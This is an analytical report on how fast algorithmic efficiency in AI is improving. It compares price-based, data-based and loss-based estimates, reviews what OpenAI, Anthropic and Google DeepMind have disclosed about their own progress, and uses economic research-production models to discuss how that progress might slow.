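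A price can fall without any change in the cost of training. Roodman and Bye (2026), summarizing the report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. This cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025, and four hundredths of a cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna just under 18 months later, a 725-fold drop. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, reports that OpenAI announced Luna on June 26, 2026, and cut its price by 80% on July 30. The dates suggest that Epoch used the lower price. If so, the drop at Luna's original price would have been about 145-fold, and the remaining factor of five came from repricing a model that OpenAI had already trained.

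Profit margins probably affect the general trend as well. The price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. This slowdown happens as each score gets older, so it is not evidence that algorithmic progress as a whole is slowing. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that competition can lower prices only to the competitive level, whereas technical progress could continue for longer.

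Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to remove some of these effects in *The Price of Progress*. They found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. When they looked only at open models, which many companies can sell in competition with one another, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, the decline was about threefold a year.

That remainder is the gain in inference that Byrnes attributes mainly to distillation. As the largest models improve, so do the small models distilled from them. Better software for running models also contributes, for example by storing their parameters with fewer bits.

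Developers can make a model cheaper to use by training it with more compute. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 20-billion-parameter model trained on about 16 trillion tokens would reach the same loss as the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The smaller model would need about 3.5 times less compute per token to run, but about 3.3 times more to train. A price index would show a large improvement even though training had become less efficient.

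Price indexes also disagree widely. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used benchmark scores to adjust the list prices of 3,208 models for quality, and found that prices only halved each year. Zhu's result differs from Roodman's partly because Roodman follows the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use many more tokens.

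Zhu found that removing the benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged but changed the yearly rate of the price index by a factor of about 1.6. This problem can also affect benchmark-based estimates of training efficiency, because a rate depends on the distances between models, which can be wrong even when the order is right. The Rosetta Stone scale's sensible ranking of models therefore does little to show that its sixfold rate is accurate.

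### How much of the gain comes from data

Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Ho, in an essay for Epoch AI, calls this the best argument for the importance of data and summarises the evidence. Developers have moved from largely unfiltered web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by AI systems and aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. The spending shows that companies expect better data to help, but not how much compute it saves.

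Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effects of better data and better training recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public collection of training text. They trained combinations of recipes and collections with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than by their losses. At the largest scale, better data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

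The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so multiplying their gains gives a rough total of 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold (0.27 OOM) a year. Better data contributed two-thirds of the progress in this experiment. The total rate is well below the 0.45 OOM a year implied by the eight-month halving time.

The experiment could overstate the importance of data at the frontier. A small model has little capacity for low-quality text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger collection of lower average quality. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, which developers have to train on repeatedly. Patel and Han add that the main contribution of new model designs may have been to make very large training runs possible at all, which an experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't measure. Some newer filters also select text by predicting whether it will improve a model's performance, so part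 of the gain may be specific to the kinds of test the designers had in mind.

However, the experiment used only public data and left out post-training. Leading companies have proprietary text written by experts, which could produce larger gains.

The cost of reproducing GPT-2 gives a similar picture. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training the model in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's open-source project nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests a rough split:

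| Source of the saving | Factor | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 0.11 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 0.10 |
| Optimisation for particular hardware and training set-ups | 2.5× | 0.06 |
| Better data | 8× | 0.13 |

Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend, a 30% yearly improvement in FLOP per dollar. Byrnes chose the others as plausible values that multiply to 600, so the split shows that his account can fit the total but doesn't independently confirm the account.

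Most of the 600-fold fall in cost can't count as algorithmic progress in a forecast, because the projection of physical compute already includes the hardware factor, and the optimisations mostly save time rather than FLOP. The learning algorithms and data together give a factor of 40 in seven years, or 0.23 OOM a year, with a halving time of about 16 months. Like Patel and Han's figure, this is a rate for catching up with a small model.

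### Whether gains from data can compound

If a company removes the junk from a collection of web pages, every later model trained on that collection benefits. But the company can remove that junk only once, so the improvement raises efficiency without adding to its later growth. Patel and Han note that developers can curate a fixed collection only so far and that there is no second internet to draw on. Byrnes similarly argues that optimisations run into physical limits, such as using 100% of a chip's capacity.

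Data from experts can keep improving for longer, because companies can always pay for material on another subject. But each purchase mainly helps with the tasks it covers, so a constant yearly gain would need a steady supply of new data as useful as the last. The cost could rise as companies run out of easy subjects.

Synthetic data is the most likely way for the gains to build on one another. A better model can write and select better training material for its successor. A successor that only imitates this material will tend to stay near the earlier model's level. But when a computer can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers can have a model attempt hard problems many times and keep only the correct solutions. Training on these solutions can teach the next model to reliably solve problems that the earlier one solved only occasionally. Patel and Han did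 not test synthetic data, and they consider its effectiveness a crucial open question.

The answer could make a large difference to a ten-year forecast. In their experiment, better data contributed 0.18 OOM a year and better models 0.09. If the gains from data continued for three more years and then stopped, the total over a decade would be 1.5 OOM instead of 2.7. After the third year, the rate would fall by two-thirds even if researchers kept improving model designs at the same pace. Forecasters can't work out when the gains from data will stop from halving times measured while developers were cleaning up their data.

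### Ho's best guess and the rate for a first arrival

In February 2026, Ho's best guess was that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year (1.0 OOM), with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He said these numbers might change from day to day. His best guess is about three times the yearly gain implied by the eight-month halving time, mainly because it includes post-training.

Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about ten times the compute on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH, a set of competition problems. The newer studies also measure progress by benchmarks instead of loss, which gives more credit to data aimed at useful tasks. The older data ended in 2023, and Ho thinks progress may have sped up since then. Not all the newer estimates are higher, however. He also lists a 2025 statistical model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that gives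 a threefold gain per year, with a 95% interval from 2× to 40×.

Ho points out a problem with extending his rate of tenfold a year into the past. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so its methods would have to be about a million times as efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiment, better public recipes and data raised efficiency only 44-fold over a similar period. Post-training, private data and improvements that grow with scale would have to supply a further factor of more than 20,000. Ho thinks data and scale both matter, but he isn't sure they add up to that much.

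The rates in this section imply quite different waits for the 6 OOM gap used earlier, with physical compute growing at 0.653 OOM a year:

| Estimate | OOM per year | Years to close the gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, nanochat | 0.23 | 6.8 | Catching up with GPT-2 |
| Patel and Han | 0.27 | 6.5 | Pre-training at 10^19 FLOP |
| Rosetta Stone, all models pooled | 0.43 | 5.5 | Models that set capability records |
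| Rosetta Stone, main estimate | 0.77 | 4.2 | Models that set capability records |
| Ho's best guess | 1.0 | 3.6 | All progress in training, including post-training |
| Roodman | 1.11 | 3.4 | Price of a benchmark score |
| MIRI | 1.2 to 1.76 | 3.2 to 2.5 | Catching up with recent models |

The Rosetta Stone estimate for record-setting models is the best starting point for forecasting when transformative AI will first arrive. It is based on models that reached new capabilities, is meant to exclude distillation, and includes some of the gains from post-training. Ho's guess is meant to cover all of these gains, but some of the evidence behind it comes from catch-up studies. The forecast should not use the price and catch-up rates.

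Even the sixfold rate may be too fast to extend over a decade, because it includes the switch to reasoning models. If that switch raised efficiency by one OOM across all benchmarks and the data cover about three years, it added 0.33 OOM a year. The remaining rate would be 0.44 OOM a year, almost exactly the rate implied by the eight-month halving time. A tenfold gain on a few benchmarks well suited to reasoning probably overstates the general effect, so the underlying rate may lie between 0.44 and 0.77 OOM a year. A forecaster could use a rate in that range and assign a separate probability to another change as large as reasoning models.

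Including post-training in the rate can also count some progress twice. Epoch's researchers had already lowered their compute requirement to allow for methods that need less compute than imitating people, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is one such method.

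## What AI developers report about their own progress

AI companies know how much compute their models took, have access to their own unreleased models, and can test each new method against the one it replaces. Outside researchers often have to estimate the compute, and they rarely see unreleased models. The companies publish little of this evidence, but in November and December 2026 some information came out about whether progress at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is speeding up or slowing down.

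### Amodei's fourfold guess

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that algorithmic progress was "maybe ~4x/year" (0.60 OOM, a halving time of six months). Steven Byrnes quotes him in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Amodei described progress as a series of "compute multipliers". With a twofold multiplier, a company can get the same score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He said frontier companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes find one of about 2, and very occasionally find one of about 10. Fourfold growth in a year would take two multipliers of 2, or seven to eight of 1.2.

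Amodei compared this with a rate of 1.68-fold a year from a paper his team had published in 2020, and thought progress had probably sped up a lot since then. That rate means a halving time of 16 months, which matches Hernandez and Brown's result for image classifiers. Amodei worked at OpenAI when they published it. If he meant that paper, the two rates are for different tasks, so the difference is poor evidence of a speed-up.

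He also said that the 2020 figure left out hardware and how efficiently models run on it. His fourfold guess may include both. FLOP per dollar improves by about 30% a year, and removing that gain would lower his guess to about 3.1-fold, or 0.49 OOM.

Byrnes's main objection is that some of these multipliers probably count the same gain twice. Suppose a company's chips do useful work at 60% of their maximum speed during training. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation falls to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the software and bring utilisation back to 60%. They might record this as a 1.5-fold multiplier, since the same chips now do 1.5 times as much work.

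If the company had doubled its number of chips, its useful compute would also have doubled, because utilisation was the same at the end as at the start. A forecaster who multiplies this twofold growth in compute by the 1.5-fold "algorithmic" gain would get a threefold increase, which is 0.18 OOM too much. Byrnes gives a second example, in which a new chip can do arithmetic with shorter numbers and engineers adapt the training method to use them. The resulting 1.3-fold saving is already included in the chip's price-performance.

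A company that counted both gains in the same year would report a fourfold improvement, but only about a twofold improvement, or 0.31 OOM, would belong in the algorithmic multiplier. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Amodei's figure includes gains that don't belong there.

Byrnes also finds the total gain implausible. Seven years of fourfold annual growth would make algorithms 16,000 times as efficient, and he thinks Amodei's remarks imply at least a 3,000-fold gain even on a cautious reading. This argument is stronger against a constant fourfold rate since 2018 than against a fourfold rate in 2025. Some of the total gain could also come from better data and from methods for handling long documents.

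### OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's measurements of how well its base models predict text. A base model has finished pre-training but not post-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards and acknowledged that releasing the numbers would help competitors see where OpenAI stands.

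The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss used in scaling laws. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does this for every token in a text, and the log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities.

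OpenAI tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, held out of training. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, analysed the results there with two colleagues. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

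A fall of 0.022 means the typical (geometric mean) probability a model assigns to the correct next token rises by 2.2%, and a fall of 0.156 means it rises by 17%. Five months at the later rate bring as much improvement as three years at the earlier rate.

This doesn't mean that algorithmic progress became seven times faster. Under a scaling law, the loss above the irreducible floor is a power of effective compute, so its rate of decline depends on how many OOM of effective compute developers add each year. For the loss to fall seven times faster, effective compute must grow at least seven times faster, and slightly more than that as the loss nears the floor. The eight-month halving time and the usual growth in physical compute together give 1.1 OOM a year. If OpenAI's base models had followed that trend before 2026, their effective compute must have grown by nearly 8 OOM a year since then,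 which is not credible. Either their effective compute grew far more slowly than the trend until 2026, or something other than effective compute changed the slope.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) provides some support for the first explanation. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier, while GPT-4.5, a larger model, had already reached about the level of the later GPT-5.5. The flat part of the curve therefore partly reflects the size of the models OpenAI chose to release.

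A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. The user says OpenAI fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used computing power it had previously been unable to use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model from that time as two years of research coming to fruition. The user does not claim to have proved this explanation but considers it the best one so far.

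If this explanation is right, neither slope is a good guide to the next decade. The early slope would be too low because some improvements could not be used until a suitable training run, and the later one would be too high because those improvements took effect at once. Over about four years, including about nine months at the faster rate, log-perplexity fell by an average of about 0.047 a year, twice the early rate but less than a third of the later one.

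### Problems with the loss measurements

The choice of test text could also have affected the slope. A company that trains on more code, or on code more like its own, will get models that predict its codebase better, even if they haven't improved at anything else. Raschka expects some future gains in pre-training to come from choices about training data, such as how much code to include.

Another concern, which Mowshowitz mentions, is that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokeniser and GPT-4o used another. Loss is an average per token, so dividing the same text into fewer, longer tokens raises the loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.50 per token on a 1,000-token file. If a new tokeniser divides the file into 900 tokens and the model predicts the whole file equally well, its loss rises to 0.56.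 That apparent setback would cancel about two and a half years of progress at the early rate.

A tokeniser change could therefore have hidden improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the early slope too flat. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its held-out dataset is small.

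Even a perfect measurement of loss would not show how much of a fall came from a larger model, more tokens, better text or a better training method. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against training FLOP, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs. The remainder would measure the combined effect of data and algorithms. To separate those two, OpenAI would have to train models with different combinations of old and new methods and data, as Patel and Han did on a small scale. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove the tokeniser problem.

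Loss also leaves out the effects of post-training. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

The two kinds of progress also differ in timing. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best public capability scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. OpenAI's loss was hardly changing at that time. The loss started to fall quickly in 2026, but two capability indices showed no matching change in trend. In a note on 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that this might explain the mismatch. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*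 (2026) describes the idea as a hypothesis that METR has reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

The loss data do not reflect the gains from reasoning models. A forecaster who used only those data in 2025 would have concluded that OpenAI's progress had nearly stopped, and might have lowered their estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress as a result.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper, welcomed OpenAI's data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Faisal noted that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, so the curves can't show which company trains more efficiently.

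### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has also had much closer access to Anthropic than outside researchers normally get. Its staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses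 gave between 1.1 and 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons for the difference: the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guessed that AI assistance with research caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but it had substantial uncertainty about this. It thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

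Compute also contributes to capability, so a doubling in the speed of capability growth does not imply a doubling in the rate of algorithmic progress. By a rough estimate from the Rosetta Stone formula, algorithms and data contributed 0.297 of the 0.55 units that the best models gained each year, and the remaining 0.253 corresponds to 4.5-fold growth in compute. The table shows what a faster rise would require if only compute growth, or only the contribution from algorithms and data, had changed.

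| Speed of capability growth | Algorithmic rate needed, if compute growth is unchanged | Compute growth needed, if the algorithmic rate is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Original rate | 0.77 OOM a year | 0.65 OOM a year |
| 1.3 times | 1.2 OOM a year | 1.1 OOM a year |
| 1.4 times | 1.3 OOM a year | 1.2 OOM a year |
| 2 times | 2.2 OOM a year | 2.1 OOM a year |

A rate of 2.2 OOM a year would mean that the compute needed for a given capability fell about 150-fold each year. Both that and 120-fold annual growth in training compute are hard to believe. If capability growth did double, compute and algorithms probably both sped up, or the relation between compute and benchmark scores has changed since the study. The formula also comes from a different index and from other companies' models, so the table is only a rough guide.

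Two writers have proposed one-off causes for part of the acceleration. One of them, the blogger nostalgebraist, argues in a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single, roughly twofold speed-up, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic's might be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which OpenAI got a year earlier. The frontier as a whole would then have sped up once rather than twice, and Anthropic's figures would partly reflect catching up.

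*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) uses an AI model's redrawing of METR's graph to suggest that capability jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest class of model, and then grew at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The distinction matters for a forecast because a jump adds a fixed amount to capability, while a steeper slope adds more every year. METR's analysis counts against a jump with no change in slope, but the data seem to fit a combination of the two about as well as they fit a clean doubling.

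### Google DeepMind's account of its progress

In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. In *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), The News International describes this self-improvement as AI systems helping researchers design, train and debug their successors, and connects it with the company's faster release schedule.

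An executive's account is weaker evidence than METR's assessment of Anthropic. AI could do much of the work without speeding up progress if it only offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements. More frequent releases don't show that progress has sped up either, since a company can release smaller improvements more often.

Capability growth can also hide a slowdown in algorithmic progress. If a company's compute growth rose from 0.65 to 0.85 OOM a year and its capability scores kept rising at the same pace, the Rosetta Stone formula would imply that its algorithmic efficiency was growing 0.20 OOM a year more slowly than before.

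### A slowdown starting now

None of the three companies has reported a fall in its overall rate of progress. A forecast in which algorithmic progress starts to decay in 2026 is consistent with these reports only if faster growth in compute is hiding the decline or the recent gains are temporary. Both are possible, but neither has direct evidence. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further.

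It is more reasonable for a forecast to start a slowdown some years from now, when there is a specific reason to expect one, than today. If the slowdown eventually halves the eight-month rate, moving its start from 2026 to 2029 adds about 0.7 OOM of effective compute. The reports are much weaker evidence for raising the long-run rate, because the sharpest accelerations may partly be delayed gains that a company can make only once.

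Pachocki expects breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, according to Lorica. He also proposed that companies agree on limits to how low a model's loss can go, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms lower the loss just as more compute does, so such a limit would restrict effective compute in pre-training. Kaplan warns that companies could respond by relying more on reinforcement learning or using the waiting time to find better training methods. Efficiency could therefore keep improving during a pause, and the gains could arrive together when the pause ended.

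Companies have the most reason to withhold the evidence that would best establish the rate of algorithmic progress, since it could help their competitors. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check how it reached them. Even access to the redacted material might not settle the question, because METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

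It isn't clear whether selective disclosure makes AI progress look faster or slower than it is. A company seeking investment benefits from reporting fast progress, while one whose safety policy imposes new duties above a certain rate of progress has a reason to report a slower one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Companies whose progress has stalled may publish nothing, which would make the industry's progress look faster than it is. This last bias matters less for a forecast of the first transformative system, because the leading companies are most likely to build it.

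## Economic theory of when the rate falls

The economic model behind Davidson's 2023 forecast can give forecasters a reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow. In the model, ideas become harder to find, so progress slows unless research effort grows fast enough to compensate.

### The research production equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. For AI, the equation is

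dA/dt = k A^(1−b) E^l

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. E is research input, such as the number of researchers or the compute they use for experiments, and k is a constant. The exponent l measures the returns to adding input at a given moment. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

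growth rate of A = k E^l / A^b

If b is above zero, each gain in efficiency makes the next percentage gain harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the most obvious explanation, that researchers find the easy ideas first.

Suppose research input grows at a steady percentage rate. E^l then grows at l times that rate, while A^b grows at b times the growth rate of A. If A^b is growing faster than E^l, the fraction shrinks and progress slows. If A^b is growing more slowly, progress speeds up. The growth rate of A therefore settles where the two balance:

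growth rate of A = (l/b) × growth rate of E

Economists call l/b the returns to research. If it equals 1, research input must grow by 0.45 OOM (2.8-fold) every year for algorithms to keep improving by 0.45 OOM a year. Over a decade, input would have to grow about 30,000-fold.

Now suppose research input stays constant. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve the equation by moving all the A terms to one side and integrating. With constant input and A starting at 1, their solution becomes

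A = (1 + b g t)^(1/b)

where g is the initial growth rate and t is time in years. The growth rate after t years is g / (1 + b g t), so it falls from the start. Efficiency still rises without limit, but only as a power of time, and each further OOM takes longer than the last.

The eight-month halving time corresponds to a g of 1.04 (the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple). The next table starts from that rate and holds research input constant. *GATE* uses a default of 0.32 for b but allows for about an order of magnitude of uncertainty, so b could also be near 1.

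| Years of constant input | Rate if b = 0.32 | Total gain | Rate if b = 1 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 OOM a year | 0 | 0.45 OOM a year | 0 |
| 3 | 0.23 OOM a year | 0.9 OOM | 0.11 OOM a year | 0.6 OOM |
| 10 | 0.10 OOM a year | 2.0 OOM | 0.04 OOM a year | 1.1 OOM |

At a constant rate, the ten-year gain would be 4.5 orders of magnitude. The speed of the decline depends on b itself, while the long-run rate under growing input depends only on the ratio l/b. Most studies estimate the ratio, so they provide little evidence about how abruptly progress would slow if input stopped growing.

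Even the ratio l/b is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated it from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. In natural-log units, research compute grew by about 1.3 a year and staff by about 0.85. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, total input grew by about 1.15. Algorithmic efficiency grew by about 1.1, so l/b is roughly 0.95. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, got a ratio of 1, using threefold yearly growth for both efficiency and input.

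Both calculations assume that progress has already settled at its long-run rate. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where research input has probably grown more slowly. Counting that work would lower the measured growth in input and raise the estimated returns. A more basic problem, reported by Erdil and colleagues, is that for many technologies, no available measure of research input explains past progress significantly better than assuming that input has no effect. The equation is a reasonable way to think about a slowdown, but it has not been well tested against historical data.

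### Experimental compute as the research input

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use the equation to predict what happens if AI companies can no longer expand their compute as fast. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

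They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress. The second assumption is plausible if researchers have more ideas than they have chips to test them on, but the team chose it partly for simplicity. It rules out a rapid acceleration in which AI researchers keep improving algorithms without more compute. They also assume that companies divide their research compute between experiments and training in constant proportions.

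Under these assumptions, physical compute and algorithmic efficiency both grow in proportion to total research compute. If growth in compute halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

The argument also holds only if the time horizon is a power law in effective compute, which would appear as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The team tested this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, much as the Rosetta Stone study did with Llama. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within families and benchmarks. The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text. Adjusting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the explained variation to 94.9%.

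The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families, and most of the time horizons are inferred from other benchmarks. More importantly, the test holds algorithms fixed, so it supports the assumed link between compute and capability but gives no evidence that slower growth in compute would slow the discovery of better algorithms.

The same slope can be used to estimate past algorithmic progress. A 1% increase in training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%. Dividing the historical growth of the time horizon by this slope gives the growth in effective compute, and subtracting the growth in training compute leaves the contribution of algorithms. By this estimate, algorithmic progress, including post-training, multiplied effective compute by 3.5 a year (0.55 OOM), with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37.

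Whitfill and colleagues then applied OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the systems must succeed 80% of the time, the delay grows from four years to seven. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

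Suppose algorithmic progress of 0.45 OOM a year accompanies compute growth of 0.65 OOM a year, a ratio of 0.69. If compute growth then falls to 0.19 OOM a year, as Eli Lifland assumed it would by 2031, and the ratio stays the same, algorithmic progress falls to about 0.13 OOM a year, a halving time of about 27 months. Effective compute would then grow by 0.32 OOM a year, half the 0.64 OOM a year it would grow by if algorithms kept improving at the old rate.

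The rate would fall to 0.13 gradually. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the transition because they think half of any adjustment takes only months. That is true while compute is growing quickly if l is close to 1, but the adjustment slows down when compute growth does. With *GATE*'s value of 0.4 for l, the first half of the adjustment would take about a year and a half, and the rest would be slower. Three years after a sudden fall in compute growth, algorithms would still be improving by 0.23 OOM a year. The ten-year gain would be 2.1 OOM, compared with 1.3 if the rate fell immediately.

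Human researchers could also soften the slowdown. When the team added them to the model, halving compute growth reduced growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The team gave researchers two-thirds of the weight, but in the essay they cite, Ho and Whitfill give two-thirds to compute. Correcting this moves the figure closer to 47%. Including researchers has a larger effect on algorithmic progress alone. In the worked case, if compute has two-thirds of the weight and staff keep growing at OpenAI's recent rate, algorithmic progress falls to about 0.20 OOM a year instead of 0.13.

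There is some evidence that researchers need less compute than the model implies. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the amount of compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

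Counting innovations doesn't show how valuable each one was, but some of the most valuable took little compute to find. A LessWrong reply to Josephson notes that researchers first found the transformer and mixture-of-experts using roughly 10^19 FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude less than a current frontier training run.

However, among innovations that needed a non-negligible amount of compute, the amount used grew 2.5-fold a year. Peter Barnett counted only the experiments in the original papers, leaving out failed attempts and much of the later testing of whether an idea works at scale. His results suggest that slower compute growth would slow algorithmic progress less than proportionally, at least at first.

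### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Compute can also limit algorithmic progress after researchers have made their discoveries. The training experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that the most valuable past innovations help more in larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a deliberately extreme model:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, T is training compute, and A is the quality of the available algorithms. The function min(A, T) returns the smaller of A and T.

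Suppose T is 100, in arbitrary units. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 with compute fixed leaves capability at T², or 10,000, because the training run is too small to use the better algorithms. If developers then increase compute to 1,000, capability rises a hundredfold to 1,000,000.

Researchers usually calculate algorithmic efficiency as the growth in capability that compute does not explain, which here means dividing C by T. Once algorithms are good enough that compute is the bottleneck, this calculation gives T itself. Measured algorithmic progress would then match growth in compute exactly, even if nobody was discovering anything new. If compute growth fell from 0.65 to 0.19 OOM a year, measured algorithmic progress would fall to 0.19 without the lag in the production equation.

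Cunningham and colleagues suggest, as an objection to their own model, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because compute was growing and companies wanted to use it. Researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that need more compute than anyone has, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, they could concentrate on getting more from runs of the existing size, as university laboratories already do. This shift, which economists call directed technical change, could keep algorithms improving at fixed compute, though nobody knows whether as many improvements of that kind remain.

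### Four forms of slowdown

These arguments lead to different paths for algorithmic efficiency. In the formulas below, G is the total gain in OOM after t years and r is today's rate in OOM a year.

| Form | Total gain after t years | Example | Gain in 5 years | Gain in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | G = r t | r = 0.45 | 2.3 OOM | 4.5 OOM |
| Lower constant rate | G = s t, with s below r | Halving time of 16 months | 1.1 OOM | 2.3 OOM |
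| Exponential decay | G = (r/d)(1 − e^(−d t)) | r = 0.45, d = 0.1 | 1.8 OOM | 2.8 OOM |
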